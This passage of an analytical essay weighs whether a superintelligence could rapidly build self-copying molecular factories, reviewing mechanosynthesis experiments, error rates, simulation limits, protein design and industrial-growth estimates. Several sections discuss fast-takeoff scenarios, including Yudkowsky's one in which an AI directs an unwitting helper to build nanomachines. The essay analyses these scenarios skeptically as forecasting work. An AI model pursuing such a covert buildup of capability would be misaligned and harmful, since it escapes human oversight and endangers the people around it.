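That difficulty disappears if people develop the factories first. Umbrello and Baum (2018) consider this case in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, a study of how atomically precise manufacturing would affect society. They conclude that the technology appears to increase AI risk, possibly by a lot, because faster computers could speed up an AI takeoff and leave people less time to train the AI to behave well. Better surveillance might partly offset this by helping governments find dangerous AI projects, but it would bring problems of its own.

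Umbrello and Baum nevertheless lean towards thinking that the technology would do more good than harm, mostly because it could help to limit climate change, although they say no definitive conclusion is possible. Another reason is that manufacturing would be a relatively small factor in AI risk, since a takeoff "depends heavily on software development". They did not estimate how much molecular computers would speed up a takeoff. On the evidence from 2025 and 2026, the speedup would depend largely on whether AI research can advance without more experiments.

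## How close are laboratories to a first self-copying molecular machine?

No laboratory has come close to building a first fabricator. In the most advanced published experiments in mechanosynthesis, researchers still place carbon atoms on silicon two at a time, at a few degrees above absolute zero. Other researchers have made DNA structures that copy themselves, but only from parts that chemists prepare, and those structures cannot build anything out of diamond.

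### From single atoms to the Nanofactory Collaboration

Researchers at IBM first positioned single atoms in 1989, when they dragged xenon atoms across a nickel surface with a scanning tunneling microscope. This instrument holds a tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap. Xenon clings only weakly to nickel, so moving it did not require breaking strong bonds. In 2003, Oyabu, Custance and colleagues in Japan broke strong bonds by mechanical force alone. They pressed a microscope tip gently into cold silicon, pulled out one chosen atom, and put a single atom back into an empty site. Five years later, members of the same group swapped atoms between tip and surface at room temperature, spelling "Si" with about a dozen atoms in an hour and a half, or several minutes per atom.

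Freitas and Merkle wanted to do this with diamond. They founded the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2001, and by 2010 it had 25 participants, most of them theorists, at 13 institutions. According to the collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, a three-year computer study finished in 2007 found nine tool tips and 65 reaction sequences that could, in theory, together build diamond, carbon nanotubes and the tool tips themselves.

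Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at Nottingham. It began in October 2008 with about $3 million for five years. Moriarty later recalled that ten months of work on diamond produced only a few poorly resolved images. On silicon, an operator can restore a misshapen tip by pushing it into the surface, where it picks up a fresh coat of silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move damaged tips to a metal sample for repair and then back again. The team switched to silicon, where it flipped surface atoms between two positions by force.

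The Collaboration had planned to run many assembly lines in parallel by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Its website now uses the past tense to describe the goal of building a nanofactory. *Nanofactory Roadmap*, by Freitas and Merkle, lists detailed plans that date from 2008 to 2010 but were released only in 2025.

By then both men were working with CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company owned by a banknote printer. In *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, Wang traces the company to a secretive startup that was already active in 2009. Wang was an early investor in that startup. CBN published its first results with a new kind of microscope in December 2025.

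### Single-use tools on a silicon wafer

An ordinary microscope tip is a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, avoided this problem by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid 0.2 millimetres tall, and the workpiece is a clean, flat terrace at its top, tens of nanometres across.

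The tools are tall molecules that stand on a flat wafer facing the probe. Each has three legs that bind to the wafer and a rigid cage with a germanium atom at its top. The germanium is bonded to a pair of carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom. As the probe passes over a molecule, the current between them produces an image of the terrace, so the researchers can inspect their work with the same molecules that do the chemistry.

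To carry out one operation, the researchers image the terrace, choose a target, and raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off, leaving a highly reactive carbon end. They line up this end with the target, turn off the voltage and bring the two surfaces together. If nothing happens, they back away, take another image and try again 0.05 nanometres closer. A successful reaction changes both the terrace and the way the molecule images it. The researchers then check the result with a fresh molecule.

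In the first tests, the tool removed a hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts, but it took the intended atom only 20 times. In the remaining attempt, the tool apparently broke, and the next approach stripped hydrogen from a large area. The team had to coat the probe with hydrogen again.

Cowie and colleagues used the same tool to add carbon. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the terrace to make a reactive site and pressed the carbon pair against it. For the transfer to work, the pair had to detach from the germanium and stay bonded to the silicon as the probe pulled away. The calculated bond strengths are 5.20 electronvolts for germanium and 5.14 for silicon, so calculation alone gave little reason to expect success. In the experiments, though, the pair nearly always stayed on the terrace. The team could also add a second pair to the first, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

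Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the same tool was far less dependable on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind only about half the time, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, and the team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they found and removed it.

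| Operation | Successful attempts | Success rate | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 (20 at the chosen atom) | 96% (71%) | 4.4 K |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | 4 K |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 4 K |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 4 K |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | 4 K |
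| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | 4 K |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% | 4 K and 77 K |

These measurements bear on a dispute from 2003, when the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine could not build by positioning molecules, because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to release what they held. Drexler replied that a tool could hold a reactive group by a chemical bond and use the geometry of its approach to determine which bond broke. *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the new work on the cryonics website Biostasis, supports Drexler and concludes that both problems turned out to be design problems in these limited systems. That seems right, because the tool holds its carbon firmly and then releases it, which Smalley doubted any tool could do reliably. But the experiments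 cover only a few reactions on very cold silicon, and they all come from one company, which keeps the underlying data proprietary.

### What separates the microscope from a fabricator

No device in these experiments made any part of itself. Chemists synthesize the tool molecules in flasks, technicians etch the probes from silicon wafers, and the microscope that positions everything is an ordinary large machine. The wafer holds a limited supply of tools, each tool can deliver its carbon only once, and no published experiment has reloaded a spent one.

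If each tool supplies two atoms, building a diamond block the size of Phoenix's fabricator, which would contain 1.4 billion atoms, would use up 700 million tools. Spaced 100 nanometres apart, the tools would cover about seven square millimetres. One of the company's microscopes can scan an area of about 10 by 7 microns, which would hold about 7,000 tools, so the operators would have to move to a new area 100,000 times.

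The error rate is also far too high. The most reliable carbon step in the table failed about 3 percent of the time. Merkle's self-copying assembler could tolerate only about 1.4 errors per billion placements, a rate some 20 million times lower. At the present rate, the chance of completing 1,000 placements without a failure is about one in a trillion. The chance of completing the four carbon steps in the table that build two neighbouring chains without a failure is about 70 percent.

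Inspection and repair could help a great deal, since the researchers already examine the surface after every approach. So far, they have corrected stray silicon atoms and misplaced reactive sites, but not misplaced carbon. Silicon removal has worked in all 163 attempts, which is encouraging, but a tool that failed 2 percent of the time would still have about a 4 percent chance of matching that record. Showing that a tool fails less than once in a billion attempts would take about three billion trials without a failure.

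Temperature could be a lasting obstacle. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas reports calculations in which the reactions for building diamond appear extremely reliable at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, several critical steps may fail in ways that ruin the product. He suggests that a nanofactory could do the chemistry in small refrigerated zones and the rest of the assembly at warmer temperatures.

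Cooling would still take a lot of power. Moving heat from 80 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least 2.75 watts for every watt removed, and real refrigerators need several times more. If Phoenix's whole factory ran that cold, removing its 200 kilowatts of heat would take at least 550 kilowatts, compared with 22 kilowatts in the original design. The factory would also need a different coolant, because the original relies on melting ice. At 4 kelvin, the minimum rises to 74 watts for every watt removed.

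### How large is the gap in speed?

The company's three papers do not report how long an operation takes. One atom per minute would be fast for a procedure in which researchers take a new image after every approach. Drexler assumed a million operations per second for each arm, which is 60 million times faster. The table applies both speeds to objects from earlier paper designs and assumes that each operation places one atom.

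| Object | Atoms | At one operation per minute | At a million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond part ten nanometres wide | 1.8 × 10⁵ | 4 months | 0.2 seconds |
| Hall's single arm | 10⁷ | 19 years | 10 seconds |
| Freitas's minimal replicator | 7 × 10⁷ | 130 years | 70 seconds |
| Solid block the size of Phoenix's fabricator | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 2,700 years | 23 minutes |

Tools that carry two carbon atoms would halve these times. The 2,700-year figure describes the present method and doesn't predict how long a first fabricator would take. Most of the delay comes from imaging and alignment, since the reaction itself is almost instantaneous. Barrera and colleagues can also remove hydrogen atoms with 20-millisecond voltage pulses. If every operation took that long, one microscope could place 1.4 billion atoms in about 11 months.

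Several microscopes could share the work, but only a few probes would fit around an object 200 nanometres wide. A project could instead have 8,000 microscopes each build one ten-nanometre part, which would take about four months even at one atom per minute. Something would then have to pick up the parts and join them into a working machine, and nobody has demonstrated that step with diamond parts of this kind.

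Errors would matter more at higher speeds. At a million operations per second, a tool that failed 3 percent of the time would make 30,000 mistakes every second, far too many for a microscope to find and correct one by one. The company's researchers get their high success rates partly by working slowly, approaching each target in small steps and stopping as soon as something changes. A fast fabricator with almost no sensors, like the one Phoenix assumed, would need reactions that work without such care.

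### Cells and DNA structures that copy themselves

Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves at about the size that nanofactory designers propose. Freitas and Merkle describe a US National Academy of Sciences workshop which concluded that a free-living cell needs at least 250 to 450 proteins, which would fit into a sphere about 250 nanometres across. This sphere has almost exactly the same volume as Phoenix's fabricator, a cube 200 nanometres on a side. The biochemist Michael Adams calculated that a cell could shrink to 172 nanometres if its surroundings supplied nearly all its ingredients ready-made.

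Biologists have tested how simple a self-copying cell can be. In 2016, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterial genome with only 473 genes and placed it in an existing cell. The resulting cells doubled about every three hours, compared with about one hour for the parent strain, which had roughly twice as many genes. Restoring 19 of the missing genes produced a sturdier version that doubles in a little under two hours. Removing genes slowed copying because some genes that a cell can live without still help it grow.

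Ribosomes in fast-growing bacteria have been measured adding up to about 20 amino acids, or roughly 300 atoms, per second to a protein. This is some 18,000 times faster than one atom per minute but about 3,000 times slower than the speed Drexler assumed for his arm. Cells make up for the slow speed by running many ribosomes at once. They also constantly recycle their components, so they can tolerate mistakes that would ruin a diamond machine.

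DNA structures come closer to an artificial self-copying machine. Researchers at New York University made small rafts of folded DNA that act as templates for new rafts. The number of copies nearly doubled with each cycle of changing temperature and ultraviolet light, and 24 cycles produced more than seven million. In 2023, members of the same group reported a DNA robot about 100 nanometres in size that grips parts, lines them up for ultraviolet light to weld, and releases the product. It can also make copies of itself in three dimensions.

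In one sense, then, a self-copying molecular machine already exists. But the robot depends on its makers for almost everything. They supply finished DNA parts and drive each step by changing the temperature and light. The robot joins a few large pieces, but the difficult chemistry of making them happens elsewhere. In the terms used for self-copying factories, its closure is very low.

Neither cells nor DNA robots offer an obvious way to make diamond. The carbon tools used in mechanosynthesis would react with water, which cells and DNA structures need around them. Soft materials also hold a tool less steadily. On a support with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre, a hundredth as stiff as a typical diamondoid part, the tip would wander by about 0.2 nanometres at room temperature, farther than the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond.

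Yudkowsky's protein route would get around this by moving to harder materials in stages, and AI-designed proteins may make the early stages easier. But at some stage a machine has to stop working in water and start handling reactive carbon, and no experiment has shown how it would do so.

### Is progress slow because the problem is hard or because few people work on it?

Skeptics think the long gaps in this record show how hard the problem is. A computational physicist who reviewed the field in 2023 guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty told the reviewer that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, more than thirty years after IBM moved its xenon atoms. He considered picking up an atom and dropping it again on demand much harder than sliding it along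 a surface.

The 2026 experiments have made that judgment partly out of date. A tool can now carry carbon to a chosen site and leave it there in more than 90% of attempts. But the company has not built a three-dimensional object, and its published work is on silicon rather than diamond.

The review also noted that, in the Collaboration's own simulations, two reactive tools that met would fuse, and a tool could also tear hydrogen atoms off its neighbour. The Ottawa team avoids this by keeping its tools well apart and leaving each tool's iodine cap on until it needs that tool. That works for a microscope that uses one tool at a time, but a fabricator with several uncapped tools working side by side would still have to keep them from touching.

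Supporters reply that the field has never had much money or many people. When the physicist Richard Jones criticized the idea in 2008, *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008) answered that several of his objections were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". The Nanofactory Collaboration values the time and equipment that its members contributed at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, which adds up to less than $4 million over ten years. One team's ten-month struggle with diamond is weak evidence about what a large program could do.

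Later events partly support this reply. Wang puts the Canadian government's agreement with CBN Nano Technologies at $40 million, and each of the company's papers has dozens of authors. The company had far more money than the Collaboration, and it went from theory to hundreds of successful carbon placements.

The Collaboration had asked for only $1 million to $5 million a year, and its schedule assumed that level of funding. Even spread over ten years, $40 million is $4 million a year, and the company had other funds. The company's longest published carbon chain has four atoms, whereas the Collaboration had expected to be a few years from selling nanofactories by this point. Lack of money explains part of the delay, but the planners also underestimated the work.

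More money might not go towards a fabricator. *A Mechanosynthesis Platform for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, a talk by the company's director of engineering, Durand, presents the technique to specialists in chip-making methods as a complement to existing ways of patterning silicon. A company could make useful quantum devices from a few well-placed atoms without ever reloading a tool, because chemists can keep supplying new tools. A self-copying machine has to reload its tools or make new ones, so an experiment that did either would be better evidence of progress towards a fabricator than one that built a longer chain of carbon.

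## Could a superintelligence skip the cycle of testing and redesign?

Engineers seldom get a new kind of machine to work on the first attempt, so they build a prototype, find its faults, change the design and build another. Skeptics of the fast scenario expect a superintelligence to go through the same cycle, because new machines tend to fail for reasons that no theory predicted, and thinking faster doesn't make an experiment run faster. The head of one molecular nanotechnology company argued in an online debate that developing the technology would take years of laboratory work, whether people or machines did it.

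Freitas and Merkle thought in 2004 that developing a first assembler, including early prototypes, could plausibly take one to two decades. Most of the estimates they knew of ranged from one to four. Suppose the job would take human engineers 15 years, that they would spend a share x of that time waiting for experiments, and that an AI thinks s times faster but cannot hurry the experiments. The AI then needs

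15 years × (x + (1 − x)/s).

The table uses the speed that Yudkowsky imagined, a million times that of a human mind.

| Share of the 15 years spent waiting for experiments | Time the AI needs |
|---|---|
| None | 8 minutes |
| 1% | 8 weeks |
| 10% | 18 months |
| 50% | 7.5 years |

To finish in a week, the AI would have to cut the waiting to about 0.13 percent of the original 15 years. The table is based on an AI that does the same experiments as people would, one after another. The case for a fast takeoff therefore depends on an AI needing far fewer experiments or running many of them at once.

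### What simulation can replace

An AI could avoid an experiment if it could calculate the result. Quantum mechanics provides equations that, solved exactly, would predict how any group of atoms behaves. The difficulty is that every electron repels every other, so an exact calculation has to consider all the ways in which the electrons can arrange themselves together. If a molecule has n electrons, half of each spin, and the calculation gives them M orbitals to occupy, the number of arrangements is

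N = [M! / ((n/2)! × (M − n/2)!)]².

Propane, with three carbon atoms, has 26 electrons. In the simplest standard description, they share 23 orbitals, which allows 1.3 trillion arrangements. Researchers managed a calculation of that size in 2024. Hexane, with six carbon atoms, has 50 electrons and 44 orbitals, which allow 2 × 10²⁴ arrangements. Just storing one number for each arrangement would take about 16 trillion terabytes. A large quantum computer might avoid much of this growth, but an AI that needed one would first have to get it built.

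Chemists therefore use approximations, which get cheaper as they leave more out.

| Method | Cost for n atoms grows as | Cost of ten times as many atoms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled cluster | n⁷ | 10 million times | Less reliable when bonds are half broken |
| Density functional theory | n³ | 1,000 times | Only approximates how electrons avoid one another |
| Classical force fields | n² or less | 100 times or less | Ignores electrons, and usually cannot make or break bonds |

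Researchers usually simulate mechanosynthesis with density functional theory. Common versions of the theory miss most of the weak attraction between nearby surfaces, so users have to add a correction. Phoenix's factory relies on this attraction to pull its joints together. Results can also depend heavily on how researchers set up the simulation. In an early simulation of a germanium tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond, the tool failed to release its carbon four times out of five, but in a later, more elaborate one it succeeded every time. No published experiment has tested that tool on diamond.

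Small errors in energy matter because the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the barrier E that the atoms have to cross:

rate ∝ e^(−E/kT).

Errors of 0.1 electronvolts are common in density functional theory. An error of that size changes the predicted rate about 50-fold at room temperature and about two-million-fold at 80 kelvin. It also exceeds the calculated difference in bond strength, 0.06 electronvolts, that the Ottawa team had to rely on before it tried placing carbon on silicon.

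### Machine-learned models of atomic forces

Machine learning has removed much of the computing time needed for simulation. In 2025, Meta, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations on groups of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about six billion hours of processor time. A model trained on such data can predict the forces between atoms about 10,000 times faster than density functional calculations, with similar accuracy for the kinds of molecules in its training data.

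A simulation of moving atoms has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so following a reaction for a nanosecond takes a million steps. If each step takes a minute with density functional theory, the simulation takes almost two years, while a model 10,000 times faster would finish it in 100 minutes.

Size is also less of an obstacle to simulation than it was. In 2023, a Harvard team used a machine-learned model to simulate the complete shell of an HIV particle in water, 44 million atoms in all. A solid block the size of Phoenix's fabricator would contain only about 32 times as many atoms.

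Accuracy is the harder problem. A model reproduces the errors in the calculations it was trained on, and it is least reliable in situations unlike its training data. In 2025, researchers found that three general-purpose models all systematically underestimated energies and forces for surfaces, defects and other arrangements far from a stable crystal. A little extra training data corrected much of the error. Mechanosynthesis takes place almost entirely at surfaces, with broken bonds and strained atoms, so a model of it would need a lot of extra data.

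In the online debate, the company head thought this data would have to come from the laboratory. Developers of protein-folding programs could learn from more than 200,000 structures that experimenters had measured, but nobody has a comparable collection for diamond machine parts. Without such measurements, an AI could train a fast model and still not know where the model was wrong.

A mechanosynthetic reaction mostly involves a few dozen atoms near the tip of the tool. An AI could apply the computationally demanding coupled-cluster method to many such clusters and use the results to check or train a faster model. These calculations would help with the reactions themselves, but the AI could not learn from them which stray molecules were in the vacuum chamber or what the worn end of a particular tool looked like.

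### Designing for predictable behavior

An engineer only needs to predict enough about a machine to make it work. Phoenix avoids most of the chemistry by using few mechanical features smaller than about a nanometre. Pieces of diamond larger than a few nanometres should behave almost like ordinary diamond, so designers can treat them as stiff solids. The smallest parts and some of the machines made from them would still need extensive atomic simulation. But a factory would use only a few kinds, and designers could combine them in many ways without repeating the simulations.

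The company head largely agreed about this part of the job. AI could greatly speed up the design of parts that are rigid, large and slow enough that mechanical forces don't break bonds, because classical methods can handle such parts with little computing power. The disagreement is mainly about the chemistry needed to make them.

Safety margins can help even there. To keep an unwanted reaction below one in a billion attempts at room temperature, a designer needs its energy barrier to be about 0.54 electronvolts higher than that of the wanted reaction, assuming the two are otherwise equally likely. If the calculation overestimates this difference by 0.1 electronvolts, the true error rate could be one in 20 million. A designer can guard against an overestimate of that size by using only reactions with a calculated difference of at least 0.64 electronvolts, but this might leave too few reactions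 to build a fabricator.

Phoenix argued similarly, in the exchange with selenite0, that good simulations of a fabricator would leave only limited uncertainties, which a designer could allow for with some extra coolant flow or tolerance for vibration. Development of the factory could therefore begin before the first fabricator existed. selenite0 answered that simulations can't reveal "unknown unknowns", which are always the biggest problem with a new technology. Margins like these protect a design only against the kinds of error its designer has thought of.

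selenite0 expected trouble from dirty feedstock, reactive molecules that leak into the vacuum, and fragments that break off experimental products. Phoenix thought that mechanical failures could come only from bonds breaking under low strain, which is extremely unlikely, or from sloppy automation, which engineers could debug. Loose fragments fit neither category very well. Phoenix's paper also admits one uncertainty that is not about chemistry at all. Nobody knew whether two diamond faces centimetres across could line up to within a few nanometres over their whole surface, and the smallest joints would need that. Larger joints might solve the problem, but somebody would have to build a pair of faces to find out.

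Yudkowsky, who has done the most to popularize the fast scenario, made a related criticism of *Nanosystems* in 2008. He found Drexler's assumptions suitably cautious except on debugging, where Drexler assumes that a broken component fails immediately, obviously, and without harming anything else. Yudkowsky compared the problem with software, where people control every bit but it still takes millions of programmers to make computers do what they want.

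A fault that stays hidden takes more work to fix than one that shows immediately. If a flaw in one device becomes apparent only after three more have been built, each by the one before it, all four have to be made again.

### Debugging at the speed of software

Ted Kaehler argued in 1996 that molecular manufacturing would not suddenly transform technology, because people would have to test each new product and technique. Phoenix replied that the amount of testing matters less when prototypes are quick and cheap to build, and compared two kinds of computer chip. A custom chip can take months and thousands of dollars to make, and one mistake may make it useless, so its designers often spend months simulating it first. A programmable chip of similar complexity can be loaded with a new design in seconds, so its designers may skip formal simulation, try the design, and fix whatever goes wrong.

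Phoenix expects a nanofactory to be more like the programmable chip, since it could deliver a prototype in a day or less. Designers could fill the empty space in a test model with monitoring equipment. They might also be able to pull out the wedges that hold its joints and split it open along any plane between blocks. But Phoenix thinks a product as complex as a modern computer program would probably have about as many bugs, and finding the cause of a failure deep inside a solid object could be extremely difficult.

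Fast fabrication would help most with measuring error rates. Confirming a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion trials, and a microscope that does one operation a minute would need 5,700 years to run them. One fabricator that places 100,000 atoms per second would need about eight hours, and the 4,096 fabricators near the bottom of Phoenix's ladder would need seven seconds. These fabricators have almost no sensors, though, so the experimenters would have to find the errors in the finished blocks.

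All of this requires a working fabricator. Until one exists, experimenters would have to build each prototype with microscopes. Even if 8,000 microscopes each made one small part at one atom per minute, a set of parts would take about four months, so three redesigns would add a year. Kaehler's objection is therefore strongest for the first device, and Phoenix's reply for later ones. Phoenix acknowledges that the paper does not address how hard it would be to create a fabricator.

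### Sixty devices, one after another

Phoenix's minimum of 40 days assumes that each of the 60 or so devices on the way to a full factory works the first time. The table shows how much time redesigns would add.

| Redesigns of each device | At one day per redesign | At one week per redesign |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 months | 14 months |
| Three | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| Ten | 20 months | 11.5 years |

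A day is close to the shortest possible time for most of these redesigns. From the first production module onward, each new device takes at least five product cycles to build. At three hours per cycle, building takes 15 hours, which leaves nine to test the device and work out what to change. At 28 hours per cycle, as in Merkle's original assembler, building takes nearly six days, so each redesign would take about a week even if the AI did its part instantly.

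The smaller devices would probably need more redesigns than the larger ones, which are mostly enlarged copies of one another. If the first 16 devices needed three redesigns each and the last 44 worked immediately, the delay would be about seven weeks at a day per redesign, or 11 months at a week. But hidden faults could make the delay much longer. If every redesign meant rebuilding four devices instead of one, the six months in the table would become two years.

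If the AI knew what it was unsure about, it could save time by testing several versions at once. With ten separate yes-or-no uncertainties, it could build all 1,024 combinations and keep the one that worked, though it would need many fabricators to build them at the same time. Even then, this might not help with a problem the AI had not foreseen, because all 1,024 versions could share it.

Completing the whole process in a month would leave very little room for mistakes. With three-hour cycles, construction would take more than a month even if nothing went wrong. With 15-minute cycles, it would take about three days, and the remaining 27 would leave enough time to redesign each device once, at about 11 hours per redesign.

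### What protein design has shown so far

Yudkowsky's one-week scenario, published in 2008, starts when an AI can predict how its proteins will fold. That part of the forecast has largely come true without a superintelligence. In a blind test in late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most single proteins nearly as accurately as experiments could measure them. By 2022, the company had published more than 200 million predicted structures. Other programs design proteins that have never existed in nature, and some of these proteins work.

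Many computer-designed proteins still fail in the laboratory. In 2023, a team led from the University of Washington used its program RFdiffusion to design proteins that would stick to five chosen targets, and about 19 percent of the designs it tested did so. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that the success rate of its program AlphaProteo ranged from 9 to 88 percent across seven targets, and that no design worked for an eighth. BindCraft, a program published in 2025, averaged about 46 percent. These rates are much higher than those of earlier methods, which often required researchers to screen many thousands of designs. But sticking to a target is one of the simpler things a protein can do. An enzyme has to hold several chemical groups in exactly the right places, and a machine part also has to move correctly and fit the other parts.

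Suppose a crude first machine needs ten different proteins, and each design has a 19 percent chance of working. The chance that all ten work is about one in 16 million. If the AI orders 20 versions of each, the chance of getting at least one good version of all ten rises to 86 percent, but somebody then has to test 200 proteins to find the good ones. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI's helper only mixes vials, so the helper would mix the bad versions in with the good. For an even chance of success without testing, each design would need a 93 percent chance of working, or 99.3 percent for a machine with 100 proteins.

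A superintelligence might reach such rates. Success rates have risen quickly with programs far from superintelligent, and Yudkowsky could fairly say that the skeptics of 2008 were too pessimistic about folding. But predicting shapes turned out to be a smaller part of the problem than his scenario suggests. Six years after AlphaFold 2, nobody has used designed proteins to build a machine that makes parts from harder materials. That is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, since most protein designers are trying to make medicines and few have tried to build such a machine.

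Testing could also become the bottleneck in other fields if AI makes new designs and hypotheses quicker to produce but no quicker to test. An AI that ran its own automated laboratories might clear the backlog of untested ideas faster, but it would need those laboratories first.

### Could it learn more from each experiment?

One participant in the debate over simulation imagined 10,000 of the best engineers and scientists, with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but no useful experiments and a limit of 10³⁰ computer operations. The participant guessed that this team would have a 40 percent chance of working out molecular nanotechnology. At the 64-bit precision common in quantum chemistry, a site with 40,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin processors would take about 24,000 years to do 10³⁰ operations.

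The company head thought the chance was zero and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, a guess that a billion years of thought wouldn't improve.

The comparison is only partly fair, because no law of nature fixes the number of fingers, while the laws that govern carbon atoms are well known. A good enough thinker could work out a lot from them. Another participant suggested that a superintelligence could notice patterns in existing data that people had missed, look for a narrow range of designs where simple rules hold, or prepare a separate plan for each possibility it could not rule out. It could also persuade a laboratory to make one especially informative measurement. The company head replied that people have little relevant data, and that any laboratory would need years to prepare for such measurements. The Ottawa experiments have since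 weakened the second point, at least for silicon.

Readers of Forethought's essay on industrial growth argued with one of its authors about the same question in a different setting. The essay uses experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to the total number that people have ever made:

cost ∝ (total made)^(−b).

In the economy as a whole, production must double three times to halve the cost, so b is about one third. A reader thought that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings because it would learn faster and need fewer experiments. The author suggested that it might learn ten times as much from each robot it built, but that this would be a one-time gain. After building 10 billion robots, it would have learned as much as people would from building 100 billion, and its costs would then fall along the same curve as before. If b is one third, learning ten times as much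 from each unit divides a product's cost by only about 2.2 at any given level of production.

The reader answered that modern engineers can calculate the load on a rope bridge and build a safe one on the first attempt, while an ancient people might have needed a thousand failures to reach the same design. The author accepted that a superintelligence might discover new research methods that gave it an advantage of 10,000 to one, or even a permanently steeper curve.

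A modern engineer can design the bridge at once because earlier builders and scientists measured how strong rope is. Nobody has made comparable measurements for most of the reactions and moving parts in a fabricator. An AI that learned ten times as much from each failure might need one redesign per device where people would need ten. At a week per redesign, that would cut the delay for the 60 devices from eleven and a half years to 14 months. To save most of those 14 months, it would have to get nearly every device right the first time.

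## Would molecular manufacturing outpace robots and chip factories?

An AI that wanted more computing hardware could get it without molecular manufacturing. It could direct human workers, build robots that build factories, or buy from a chip industry that is already growing fast. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they label a "rough research note", Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect industry to grow in three stages, each faster than the last: human workers directed by AI, then factories run entirely by robots, then nanotechnology.

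### From human workers to robot factories

In the first stage, workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI watch them and give instructions. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would roughly double output per worker, because the best manual workers produce up to twice as much as the average. Better management would then triple output per worker, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers displaced by AI would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would multiply total output by 12, which they round to about ten and think possible within a few years.

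This gain happens only once, and computing hardware might get less of it than other products because chip factories already run day and night. One reader pointed out that better instructions would add little at metal and chemical plants for the same reason.

In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. One is to divide the physical capital of US manufacturing by the value it produces in a year. In 2022 those figures were $5.4 trillion and $2.6 trillion (the essay prints billions, apparently a slip), so

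doubling time = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

They expect nonstop operation to make up for the cost of replacing human labor, and they expect better management by AI to cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The other estimate starts from the price of a humanoid robot, about $100,000. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, enough to pay for another robot in five months. But a robot's current price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. If the owner normally spreads that cost over ten years and the number of robots has to double in one year, the yearly charge for the factory rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also cost much more than building them in a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years,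 then halve it because AI would replace the paid human thinking that goes into each robot.

They put more weight on the first method, but it counts only manufacturers' capital, and a new factory also needs mines, power stations and builders. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers the whole supply chain, using government tables of what each of 398 US industries buys from the others. Binder calculates how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made, then adds complications one at a time. The table gives the results for factories that run around the clock, as in wartime, except for maintenance.

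| Complication added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labor is free) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder (2026) assumes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the figure in the second row rises from 11 months to 18. That is a larger effect than Binder suggests in saying that such a cost increase would not matter significantly.

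These rates apply to an economy that has already shifted to making mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. Someone who shared an interview with Binder, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. That is fair, because the method calculates a maximum. Still, two quite different calculations give roughly a year, and neither needs new manufacturing technology beyond capable robots.

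### Getting from a year to a few days

For the third stage, Davidson and Hadshar rely partly on experience curves. They collected estimates of how many times production must double to halve a product's cost. The estimates are one to ten doublings for the chemical industry, about three for the economy as a whole, and only 0.2 for computer chips. For robots they found a single estimate of one doubling, from an investment firm that did not publish its data. They settle on one to five doublings.

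They then assume that robots half as costly to make will multiply twice as fast. If halving the cost takes k doublings, and the number of robots grows from N₀ to N, the doubling time falls from T₀ to

T = T₀ × (N₀/N)^(1/k).

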